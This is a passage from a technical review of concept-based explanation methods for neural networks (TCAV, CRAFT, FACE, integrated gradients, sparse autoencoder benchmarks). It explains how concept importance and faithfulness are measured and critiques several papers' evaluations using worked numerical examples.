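The directional derivative comes from TCAV, and ACE and ICE both adopted it. Kim and colleagues score a class by the share of its images with a positive derivative, ignoring the derivative's size. In the linear example, the derivatives are 7 and −1 for every image, so the TCAV scores are 1 and 0, but a concept with a derivative of 0.01 would also score 1. Their significance test retrains the direction, typically 500 times, with different random images and checks whether the scores differ from 0.5, which protects against a meaningless direction but not against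 a tiny effect.

The derivative also doesn't show whether the concept is present. It is 7 for v₁ even in sample 2, which contains no v₁. *Best of both worlds* (2021) likewise notes that in TCAV, a high derivative shows that the gradient lines up with the concept, but not how much the concept contributed to the decision.

Multiplying by the coefficient solves this problem. It also removes the effect of the concept's arbitrary length, since doubling v₁ doubles its derivative and halves its coefficient. Integrated gradients goes further and averages the slope over the whole path from no concepts to the full set. Its scores always add up to s(u) − s(0), because adding up the slope along a path gives the total change. (Anyone implementing it should use the formula in the appendix of the 2023 framework paper, since the one in the main text is right only for a path that starts at zero. The appendix's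 result for the linear case is too small by half, which doesn't affect rankings.)

For CRAFT, Fel and colleagues chose the total Sobol index because the gradients of large networks are noisy, and they expect more noise the further the layer is from the output. Bhusal and colleagues use the same index for FACE. It multiplies every coefficient by its own random number mⱼ between 0 and 1 and records how the score Y varies:

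Sⱼ = E[Var(Y | all the other m's)] / Var(Y)

The numerator is the variance that mⱼ causes when the other random numbers are fixed, averaged over their possible values. It therefore includes the interactions of concept j with other concepts. In the linear example, Y = 14m₁ − m₂ for sample 4. The two terms have variances of 196/12 and 1/12, so the indices are 0.995 and 0.005.

A variance has no sign, so the value 0.005 doesn't show that v₂ counts against the class. For this reason, *Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) uses integrated gradients instead of Sobol indices.

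### Which measures are optimal at the last layer

In the framework paper, Fel and colleagues proved that four measures are optimal on three tests if the factorised layer is the last one before the class scores. The measures are gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE, which averages the score over random masks that leave concept j fully switched on. Two of the tests remove or add concepts in order of importance and track the score. The third removes random groups of concepts and correlates the drop in the score with the group's total importance.

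The proof assumes that the score is a sum of separate contributions. Removing them from largest to smallest then lowers the score at least as fast as any other order. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion all return the exact contributions, which are 14 and −1 for sample 4. RISE returns (13 + 14)/2 = 13.5 and (13 − 1)/2 = 6. This order is correct, which is all that the first two tests need, but a reader would take the 6 to mean that the second concept supports the decision, when its contribution is negative.

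The Sobol index, which CRAFT uses, is not on the list because at this layer it ranks concepts by the square of their contribution. A concept that contributes −5 therefore ranks ahead of one that contributes 3, and removing the negative concept first raises the score. The Sobol index does give the optimal order when all the contributions in an image are non-negative.

At this layer, multiplying the dictionary by the class weights gives the exact contribution per unit of each concept, so no estimation is needed. Even here, the theorems apply only to the raw class score. The probability that the model outputs also depends on the scores of all the other classes.

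### What fails at earlier layers

Suppose the rest of the network adds the activations of neurons 1 and 3 and caps the sum at 2, which a ReLU can do as 2 − max(0, 2 − a₁ − a₃). Sample 3, (2, 2, 2), contains one unit of each concept and scores 2. It would still score 2 with either concept alone, and would score 0 with neither.

| Measure | v₁ | v₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Directional derivative | 0 | 0 |
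| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 1 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Three of the measures miss both concepts, because neither a small step nor removing one concept changes the score. Integrated gradients divides the score of 2 equally between the two concepts. The Sobol indices add up to more than 1 because the interaction counts towards both concepts.

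I would use integrated gradients at an earlier layer, with the Sobol index as a check where gradients are noisy. However, both methods average over scaled-down mixtures of concepts that may never have occurred in training, and their results depend on treating "all coefficients zero" as the neutral starting point.

One number per concept cannot show that either of two concepts is enough for the prediction. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches for *sets* of concepts, which come from text descriptions instead of a learned dictionary. One kind is a minimal set that keeps the prediction when everything else is erased. The other is a minimal set that changes the prediction when it is erased. In the capped example, if the class wins whenever its score is above 1, {v₁} and {v₂} are each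 sufficient, and only erasing both changes the prediction.

With 25 concepts, there are millions of sets to consider. Canizales and colleagues reduce the computation needed for each check by assuming that restoring an erased concept never overturns the original prediction. They report evidence for this in their models, but a concept that counts against the class can violate this assumption. For example, if three concepts contribute 5, 2 and −3, and the class wins when the total is above 0, then keeping only the 2 preserves the prediction, but restoring the −3 lowers the total to −1 and overturns it.

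Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, change the model instead. They build it from layers without added constants, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix that depends on that input. They also place a sparse autoencoder inside the model, so that the prediction uses only the rebuilt activations. For any one image, the layers after the autoencoder act as a single matrix, so the concepts' contributions add up exactly to the class score, whichever layer the concepts come from. In their example, an early concept for the colour yellow contributes 4.3% of the score for "school bus".

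This can't explain a model already trained in the ordinary way. An exact sum also doesn't predict the effect of removing a concept, because the removal changes the matrix as well. Integrated gradients has the same limitation. In the capped example, its scores add up to 2, yet removing a concept worth 1 doesn't lower the output.

### How much of the real score the concepts explain

All the measures for ordinary models describe g(Vu), the score of the rebuilt activations, while the model computed g(a). Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, relate the two through three errors, each a root mean square over the inputs:

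- The **completeness error** is the smallest error that *any* function could achieve in recovering the model's output from the coefficients.
- The **fidelity error** is the difference between the model's output and its output on the rebuilt activations.
- The **reconstruction error** is the distance between a and Vu.

They prove that

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error,

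where L, the Lipschitz constant, is the largest factor by which g can magnify a difference between two activations. The left inequality holds because rebuilding the activations and applying g is one of the functions allowed. The right one follows from the definition of L.

The one-concept factorisation of the small example shows how the three can differ. With the weights (3, 1, −1), L is √11 ≈ 3.32. The reconstruction error is 1.08 per sample, so the bound on the fidelity error is 3.58. The actual fidelity error is 2.67. The completeness error is 0 because the four samples have different coefficients, so a lookup table could assign the right score to each. A low completeness error means only that the coefficients contain the information, and a person needs much more than that from an explanation.

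The bound is often too loose to use. It is calculated as if all the reconstruction error lay in the direction to which g is most sensitive, but real errors spread over many directions. Kůr and colleagues tested five extraction methods on a ResNet-50 with 5, 25 and 50 concepts. Just before the final layer, the fidelity error was about a quarter of the bound. After the last residual stage, where the network still has to average over positions, it was about a tenth, because errors at different positions partly cancel. If more layers follow, the standard way to bound L is to multiply the layers' constants, which can make it much too large. Measuring the fidelity error directly takes only one extra run of g per image, so the bound is mainly useful for explaining why better reconstruction tends to help.

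Their result on contributions is more useful. If the rebuilt activations are a weighted sum of concepts and g is a weighted sum plus a constant, then occlusion, gradient times input and insertion (adding one concept to an empty baseline) all give a concept the same contribution. The contributions plus the baseline score exactly equal the score from the *rebuilt* activations, so any difference from the model's own score is the fidelity error.

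That difference can be large. In the ResNet-50 experiment, the contributions added up to the rebuilt score except for rounding, but the rebuilt score for the class being explained was off by about 6. If only that score changes, a difference of 6 changes the odds of the class against any other by a factor of about 400. At most 50 concepts had to cover images from all the ImageNet classes, so a dictionary for a single class would probably rebuild the score more accurately.

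At the last layer, the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild, r = a − Vu, contributes w·r to the score. For the slightly distorted sample from earlier, (4, 1.5, 0), NMF finds 1.9 units of v₁ and none of v₂. The score of 13.5 is 13.3 from v₁ plus 0.2 from the remainder. An explanation that lists the remainder as its own item always adds up to the real score, and readers can tell from a large remainder that the named concepts don't explain much.

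For a curved g, Kůr and colleagues bound the gap between the rebuilt score and the sum of contributions by M√(E‖u‖⁴), where M limits how quickly the gradient can change. In their tests with a nonlinear decoder, this bound was 100 to 1,000 times larger than the actual error. The bound also may not hold for ReLU networks, because their gradient jumps wherever a neuron switches on, so a finite M may not exist. The decoder in their tests also contained ReLUs, and they estimated M from sampled pairs of points.

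### Why this class and not another

Adding the same amount to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged. A concept that adds 1 to the "beagle" score and 5 to every other score would seem to support "beagle" while making it less likely. Comparing the concept's contributions to two class scores avoids this mistake.

A second class with weights (2, 1, 0) gains 5 from each unit of v₁ and 1 from each unit of v₂, so its score for sample 4 is 11. The winning class scores 13, a margin of 2. v₁ adds 14 to the winning class's score but also 10 to the second class's, so it contributes 4 to the margin. v₂ lowers the winning class's score by 1 and raises the second class's by 1, so it contributes −2.

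Visser and colleagues apply integrated gradients to this margin. They extracted ten concepts from the beagle class and asked why a ResNet50 prefers "beagle" to "English foxhound", two classes it often confuses. One of these concepts strongly favoured the foxhound. Another was important for "beagle" in general but much less so for telling the two apart. Several important concepts raised both scores, so their effects on the margin largely cancelled out. More of the same ten concepts clearly favoured "beagle" when the alternative was the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the model confuses with beagles less often. Visser and colleagues advise caution about the exact sizes of the contributions, since NMF loses information, and put more trust in their signs and order.

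### Locating a concept in the image

Because CRAFT averages over positions, it must trace a coefficient back to the pixels that raised it. A solver computes the least-squares coefficients iteratively, so there is no single formula to differentiate.

Fel and colleagues use the conditions that hold at the solution instead, a technique called implicit differentiation. A concept with a positive coefficient must leave the error flat: raising or lowering it slightly makes no difference to first order. A concept held at zero normally stays there after a tiny change in a. If V₊ contains only the concepts with positive coefficients, then with the dictionary fixed,

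∂u₊/∂a = (V₊ᵀV₊)⁻¹V₊ᵀ,

and the derivatives of the other coefficients are zero.

In sample 4 both concepts are present, and the formula gives derivatives of (0.42, 0.17, −0.08) for the coefficient of v₁ and (−0.08, 0.17, 0.42) for that of v₂. Raising neuron 1 increases the coefficient of v₁ and slightly lowers that of v₂. Raising neuron 2, which both concepts share, increases both coefficients equally. In the distorted sample (4, 1.5, 0), only v₁ is present. Its derivatives are (0.4, 0.2, 0), and those of v₂ are all zero. The ordinary pseudo-inverse does not include the constraint, so it would still give v₂ non-zero derivatives.

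By the chain rule, multiplying ∂u/∂a by the derivatives of the activations with respect to the pixels gives the effect of each pixel on each concept's coefficient. This takes one backward pass per concept. Any heatmap method that uses gradients can then take a concept's coefficient as its target instead of a class score. Heatmaps can also be made without gradients, by hiding part of the image, solving the least-squares problem again and checking whether the coefficient drops.

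These maps show where the model detected a concept, but not whether the concept mattered, so they need an importance score beside them. They also inherit the faults of the heatmap method, including noisy gradients.

### The astronaut and the shovel

The astronaut that ResNet50 took for a shovel shows how the steps fit together. With CRAFT, the explanation by Fel and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Learn 25 concepts from crops of the images that the model labels "shovel".
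2. Find the astronaut photograph's coefficients for those concepts.
3. Vary the coefficients, and rank the concepts by their effect on the "shovel" score.
4. Name the top concepts from their crops. The two most influential were "dirt" and "ski pants".
5. Trace both coefficients back to the pixels to see which parts of the photograph produced them.

An ordinary heatmap of the "shovel" score only shows which parts of the image affected the score. Naming the concepts adds a reason that someone can act on. To make the model rely less on ski pants, for example, one could add training photographs of shovels without ski pants and of ski pants without shovels.

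The explanation still has gaps. The dictionary comes entirely from images labelled "shovel", so it may represent a spacesuit as ski pants because it has nothing closer. The remainder r would show how much of the "shovel" score the dictionary doesn't account for. ImageNet also has no class for astronauts, so every possible label was wrong. It would be more informative to ask why the model chose "shovel" over the runner-up, and dirt may matter less to that choice if it supports both labels.

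### Grouping images by their main concept

One decision doesn't show whether a mistake is typical. In the framework paper, Fel and colleagues compute the importance of every concept in every image of a class and note which concept is most important in each image. For each concept, they report its *prevalence*, which is how often it is the most important, and its *reliability*, which is the model's accuracy on those images. They also plot the images by their importance scores, so two images lie close together if the model uses concepts in a similar way to classify them, even if their activations differ.

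For "lemon", the texture of the peel came first in 90% of the images. The other concepts were the shape of a lemon wedge, green objects hanging on a tree, and a pile of round, yellow objects. When the pile came first, the model was right only 40% of the time. The plot also helped explain individual errors. The model classified an orange as a lemon because of its peel, and part of a cathedral roof as a lemon because it was wedge-shaped.

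A developer can use a low reliability to choose which images to inspect, but the 40% may be based on few images. The three less common concepts share only 10% of the images. In a class of 1,300, that is about 43 images each if they share equally, and the margin of error on 40% would be about 15 percentage points either way. Keeping only the top concept also hides any concept that comes a close second. If one concept always contributes 5 and another always contributes 4.9, the second has a prevalence of zero, although the model depends on it almost as much. Averaging the signed contributions over the class would reveal such a concept.

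## Testing whether the explanations are faithful and useful

Researchers check whether a model uses the concepts in an explanation by changing those concepts and observing the output. They check whether the explanation helps people by asking them to predict what the model will do. An explanation can do well on either test and badly on the other.

### Removing and restoring concepts

A deletion test sets the concepts' coefficients to zero, most important first, and passes the rebuilt activations to g after each step. If the explanation is faithful, the class score or accuracy should fall quickly. An insertion test starts with every coefficient at zero and restores the concepts in the same order, and the output should recover quickly if the explanation is faithful. Each test is usually summarized by an area on a plot of the output against the share of concepts removed or restored.

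Papers score deletion in opposite directions. If removing an explanation's four concepts one at a time lowers accuracy from 100% to 40%, 10%, 0% and 0%, the area under the accuracy curve is 0.25 and the area above it is 0.75. In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues plot deletion curves, where lower is better. Bhusal and colleagues report the area above the curve, so higher is better.

These tests measure the combined quality of the dictionary and the importance ranking. To compare rankings alone, Fel's team kept the concepts fixed and ordered them once by Sobol index and once by TCAV score. On more than 100,000 images, the Sobol order gave steeper curves for both deletion and insertion. This is a good reason to rank concepts by Sobol index rather than TCAV score, but it doesn't show that the concepts are the right ones.

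A useless dictionary can also score well. A single concept close to the class's average activation can be enough to restore the prediction without revealing anything about the parts of the object.

### Activations the model never produces

Setting a coefficient to zero, or starting an insertion test from all zeros, can create activations that no real image would produce. How g responds to them may have little to do with how the model handles photographs.

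Suppose concepts v₁ and v₂ always occur together at equal strength, so that u₁ = u₂. Three networks that compute the score as 2u₁, u₁ + u₂ and 2u₂ would then give the same score on every real image. Deleting v₁ would remove all of the score in the first network, half in the second and none in the third, although training gave no reason to prefer any of them. A network's score might also fall whenever its activations are unlike those it produced in training. Deleting an irrelevant concept would then lower the score too.

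A simple control is to delete randomly chosen concepts of similar size and check that deleting concepts in the explanation's order does clearly better. Another is to replace a coefficient with its value from a different image instead of with zero. Each coefficient is then realistic, although the combination may still be unrealistic.

### Adding the model's predictions to NMF

FACE, the method of Bhusal and colleagues, is based on the observation that a small reconstruction error can change a prediction. For example, sample 4 of the small example is (4, 3, 2). If two classes have weights (3, 1, −1) and (2, 1, 0), the first class's score is 2 higher than the second's. The reconstructions (5, 3, 3) and (3, 3, 3) both have a squared error of 2, which is 7% of the sample's squared length, but (5, 3, 3) keeps the first class ahead by 2 and (3, 3, 3) produces a tie.

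FACE kept the right label for every class in the test where CRAFT kept it for only 40% of the trains. To do so, it minimises

½‖A − UVᵀ‖² + λ·KL(p ‖ q), with no negative entries in U or V.

Here p is the list of class probabilities from the original activations, and q is the list from the rebuilt activations. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of p·log(p/q) over the classes. It is zero only if p and q are identical, and λ sets its weight.

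Pinsker's inequality turns a small divergence into a limit on how far the probabilities can move:

|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … ≤ √(2·KL(p ‖ q))

For (3, 3, 3), the probabilities change from 0.88 and 0.12 to 0.5 and 0.5. The divergence is 0.33, so the limit is 0.81, and the actual change is 0.76. (The paper calls the left side the total variation distance, which is really half of this sum.)

The inequality holds for any reconstruction, including CRAFT's, and FACE only makes the right side smaller. On ImageNet with a ResNet-34, the average divergence was 0.220 for FACE and 0.240 for CRAFT, which gives limits of 0.66 and 0.69. Both limits allow about a third of the probability to move between classes, so the guarantee is only slightly stronger for FACE in this test.

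Two of the paper's other theoretical claims are too strong. For a fixed network, low reconstruction error gives some control over predictions, through the (often loose) bound that Kůr and colleagues proved, whereas the paper claims it gives none. A small divergence also doesn't guarantee the paper's claim that the model is nearly linear in the concepts, because the divergence compares the output at two points and the function can still curve sharply around them.

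The experiments are more persuasive. Bhusal's team used 10,000 images from ten ImageNet classes, 5,000 from five COCO classes and 4,000 celebrity portraits from CelebA. They sorted the portraits into black hair, blond hair, grey hair and wearing a hat. They extracted 25 concepts with each method. Each table cell gives the result for ResNet-34 and then for MobileNetV2, and higher is better for insertion and deletion.

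| Images | Method | Reconstruction error | KL divergence | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ICE | 0.296 / 0.117 | 0.359 / 0.469 | 0.908 / 0.916 | 0.484 / 0.346 |
| ImageNet | CRAFT | 0.451 / 0.191 | 0.240 / 0.400 | 0.932 / 0.886 | 0.752 / 0.646 |
| ImageNet | FACE | 0.497 / 0.180 | 0.220 / 0.221 | 0.969 / 0.974 | 0.891 / 0.882 |
| COCO | ICE | 0.308 / 0.111 | 0.596 / 0.631 | 0.883 / 0.906 | 0.632 / 0.485 |
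| COCO | CRAFT | 0.457 / 0.192 | 0.600 / 0.793 | 0.861 / 0.764 | 0.691 / 0.571 |
| COCO | FACE | 0.462 / 0.166 | 0.458 / 0.296 | 0.971 / 0.974 | 0.894 / 0.905 |
| CelebA | ICE | 0.148 / 0.135 | 0.212 / 0.121 | 0.910 / 0.858 | 0.365 / 0.385 |
| CelebA | CRAFT | 0.498 / 0.247 | 0.110 / 0.160 | 0.953 / 0.960 | 0.604 / 0.592 |
| CelebA | FACE | 0.375 / 0.156 | 0.021 / 0.022 | 0.971 / 0.978 | 0.635 / 0.649 |

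FACE has the lowest divergence and the best insertion and deletion scores in all six comparisons. Its reconstruction error is higher than ICE's in all six, and higher than CRAFT's for ResNet-34 on ImageNet and COCO. One would expect this trade-off from an objective with two terms.

FACE has a *lower* error than CRAFT in the other four comparisons, which I wouldn't expect. CRAFT minimises only this error, so a fully converged run should do at least as well as FACE on the table it was fitted to. The two methods probably differed in how well their solvers converged, or in some other detail, which may explain part of FACE's lead.

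The weight λ also needs tuning, and the best value varies widely. Bhusal and colleagues tried values from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10¹⁵. For their test of the number of concepts, they used 10⁻⁵ on ImageNet and COCO and 10⁵ on CelebA, values at which accuracy, insertion and deletion were all high. Choosing λ by the same scores that are later used as evidence gives FACE an advantage over CRAFT and ICE.

All the deletion scores are low on CelebA, which the paper attributes to the dataset having only four classes. A simpler reason may be that, with every concept removed, the network gets the same blank input for every image and always gives the same answer. If the four classes are equally common, that answer is right 25% of the time, so the accuracy can't end at zero.

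The sparsity scores raise a bigger doubt. With 25 concepts, the Gini index of importance reaches its maximum of 0.96 when one concept has all the importance. On COCO, FACE scored about 0.95 and CRAFT scored 0.87, which is about the score for three equally important concepts and no others. Bhusal's team counts a high index as an advantage because a short explanation is easier to read. But FACE may also have put most of what identifies a class into one direction, much like the average activation in the useless dictionary.

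Bhusal and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no human study, which is the only way to settle whether FACE's concepts are readable. For the class "grey hair", CRAFT's top concept showed hair, ICE's showed foreheads and FACE's showed facial features. The researchers conclude that the model relies on facial features. That could be true, but a concept that mixed unrelated features would look equally surprising.

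### Can people predict the model's answers?

Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT on people, using an existing benchmark. Participants study images with the model's predictions and an explanation, and try to work out the model's rules. They then predict its output for new images. The utility score is their average accuracy over three sessions, divided by the accuracy of people who trained without explanations.

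The benchmark has three scenarios: finding a bias in a classifier of huskies and wolves, learning how a model classifies leaves that non-experts struggle to tell apart, and understanding why a model confuses red foxes with kit foxes.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (average accuracy) | 1 (61.6%) | 1 (75.2%) | 1 (59.9%) |
| Best heatmap method | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
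| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and their locations | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

The full version of CRAFT raised accuracy on huskies and wolves from 61.6% to 94.5%. This is the best evidence that NMF concepts can help people. Showing the concepts' locations mattered a lot in this test, because the concepts alone did only slightly better than the best heatmap.

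The gain on leaves was much smaller. People given CRAFT's explanations were right 86.1% of the time, compared with 84.8% for those given the simplest kind of heatmap.

CRAFT made people less accurate on the fox images. Their accuracy averaged 52.2%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, and fell from 56.5% in the first session to 49.4% in the last. No heatmap method beat the baseline either. Biases are probably easiest to explain with concepts, because one or two concepts can express a bias. Telling two similar foxes apart may depend on small differences in degree that a group of crops doesn't show.

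An explanation can help people predict a model's answers without being faithful. For example, if a model relied on white backgrounds and the explanation named snow, people would predict most answers correctly even though the explanation was slightly wrong.

### Language models in place of participants

Studies with people are expensive, so Poché and colleagues used language models as the participants in ConSim. Each run has up to three stages:

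1. The language model reads a description of the task and, in some runs, a list of the important concepts for each class.
2. It sees 20 texts with the classifier's answers, sometimes with the importance of each concept in each text. Some runs skip this stage.
3. It predicts the classifier's answers for 20 new texts without any further explanation.

The classifier gets half of the 40 texts wrong, so a language model can't do well just by solving the task. The texts are short biographies to sort by occupation, two sets of film reviews to sort by opinion, and tweets to sort by emotion. With GPT-4o-mini as the participant, more than 23,000 runs cost about $7.

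Poché's team compared methods only under identical conditions and ranked them by how many of the others they beat:

| Rank | Explanation |
|---|---|
| 1 | NMF |
| 2 (tied) | Sparse autoencoder; independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent directions |
| 4 | Individual neurons |
| 5 | No explanation |
| 6 | PCA |
| 7 | Singular value decomposition |

NMF ranked first on all four sets of texts, but the researchers could test it on only two of the five classifiers. These were versions of DistilBERT and T5 that they had trained further after adding a ReLU. On that version of DistilBERT, individual neurons ranked first and NMF second. The autoencoders mostly followed a 2023 recipe, and Poché and colleagues think these autoencoders' results understate what newer autoencoders can do.

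Explanations helped the language model only when the researchers replaced class names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0", and the gain was then clear. When the model had the real names, it seemed to solve the task directly, without using the concepts.

Some of that gain may not come from understanding the classifier. In runs without the second stage, a participant who gets no explanation can only guess which number stands for which occupation, but one who sees a class linked to "nurses", "nurse" and "nursing" can tell which occupation it is. The runs that include examples are a fairer test, because the language model can work out the names from them without the concepts.

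Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro also ranked NMF first in a smaller comparison. But agreement between language models doesn't show that people would agree. Poché's team cites earlier work in which conclusions from language models tended to match those from people, but admits there is no proof of this for its own ranking. I would trust ConSim to identify poor methods such as PCA, which also did badly with human participants in the ICE study, but not to choose between methods that are nearly tied.

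### Benchmarks for sparse autoencoders

For SAEs trained on language models, the standard set of tests comes from Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*. It has eight measures:

| Measure | What the test does |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Replaces activations with their reconstructions and measures how well the model still predicts text |
| Automated interpretability | Has a language model describe a concept, then predict from the description which texts activate it |
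| Sparse probing | Classifies texts using only one or a few concepts |
| Absorption | Checks whether a general concept, such as "starts with S", fails on words it should cover |
| RAVEL | Swaps coefficients between two inputs, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language spoken there |
| Unlearning | Suppresses concepts to remove knowledge of dangerous biology while keeping other knowledge |
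| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Removes concepts for gender, for example, from a classifier of professions that has learned to rely on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Removes the concepts for one class and checks that classifiers for other classes still work |

Karvonen's team trained over 200 SAEs of seven types. The types that reconstructed activations best were often not the best on other measures. At typical values of L0, Matryoshka SAEs led on five of the eight measures (absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP), although their reconstructions were slightly worse than those of TopK and BatchTopK. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and automated interpretability for every type, but worsened absorption and, for most types other than Matryoshka, SCR.

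A year later, one of the benchmark's own authors found serious faults in it. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested six of the measures and recommends against using SCR and TPP at all:

- **Noise.** Five runs of TPP on the same SAE, with 50 concepts removed, gave an average of 0.094 and a standard deviation of 0.021. A difference between two single runs would have to exceed 0.083 to be reliable.
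- **Training.** With 500 concepts removed, both scores *fell* as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better.
- **Known concepts.** Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial data with known concepts. With ten concepts removed, the TPP score had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how well a dictionary matched the true concepts. For SCR the correlation was 0.65 with ten removed and −0.64 with 500. Even with ten removed, SCR put a perfect dictionary below 11 of the trained ones.

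Sparse probing did better, with a correlation with the truth between 0.48 and 0.87 on tasks involving concepts the SAEs had the capacity to represent. The most reliable version uses 113 datasets instead of five, but even it does poorly at separating similar SAEs. When Chanin compared four variants of the Matryoshka design, only seven of 34 scores separated them better than chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

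Small gains on this benchmark from a single training run are very weak evidence. The case for Matryoshka SAEs therefore has to rely on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing, and it is still reasonable, particularly for absorption, where the differences were large.

### Random dictionaries and simple baselines

A dictionary that has learned nothing should not score well. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by giving SAEs random starting values and freezing parts of them. In one version the concept vectors never change, in another the encoder's directions never change, and in a "soft-frozen" version each concept vector must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The language model was fully trained.

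| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Frozen baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These baseline figures seem to be for the soft-frozen version, since the loss of variance explained is close to what the paper reports for it. That version is only partly random. Its encoder is trained, and the similarity limit of 0.8 lets each vector turn by up to 37° from its starting direction, so a vector that starts at right angles to a true concept can reach a similarity of 0.6 with it.

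Even so, the results cast doubt on the measures. Automated interpretability depends only on *when* a concept is active, which the encoder determines, so a concept can score well even if its vector points in the wrong direction. The gap of 0.03 in sparse probing is also small. Chanin estimates that two single runs of the one-concept version must differ by 0.035 for the difference to be meaningful, although Korznikov's team repeated its main setting with three seeds.

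In SAEBench, all the SAEs on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B clearly beat the 0.65 scored by classifiers that used single coordinates of the residual stream. But the frozen baseline also did, with 0.69, so beating single coordinates doesn't show that an SAE has learned meaningful concepts.

Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known concepts, some much rarer than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the concepts and the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

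Another control is to randomise the language model. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues in which SAEs trained on transformers with random weights still produced concepts with plausible automatic descriptions. A convincing description is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned the concept. The earlier test on a random GPT-2 showed that stability across seeds is a better check.

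Chanin also summarises two studies from 2025 in which simpler methods outperformed SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues found that classifiers built on SAE concepts did worse than plain logistic regression, including when data was scarce, labels were noisy or the test data differed from the training data. In *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues found that steering a model with SAE concepts worked worse than prompting it or steering with a difference of means. On RAVEL, a supervised method scored 0.87 in tests by Karvonen and colleagues, while a widely used SAE scored 0.71 in separate tests by Chanin.

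One reply is that *SAEs are good for steering if you select the right features*, as Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) titled their paper. Selection could have affected, for example, the comparison by Shafran and colleagues, who found that semi-NMF steered better than public SAEs but had picked the SAE concepts at random.

Another defence of SAEs is that logistic regression and difference of means need labelled examples, so they can't reveal a concept that nobody thought to label. I think this is the better argument, but it makes the random baselines more worrying, because someone who uses a dictionary to discover unknown concepts has no labels to check them against and has to rely on scores that a partly random dictionary can nearly match.
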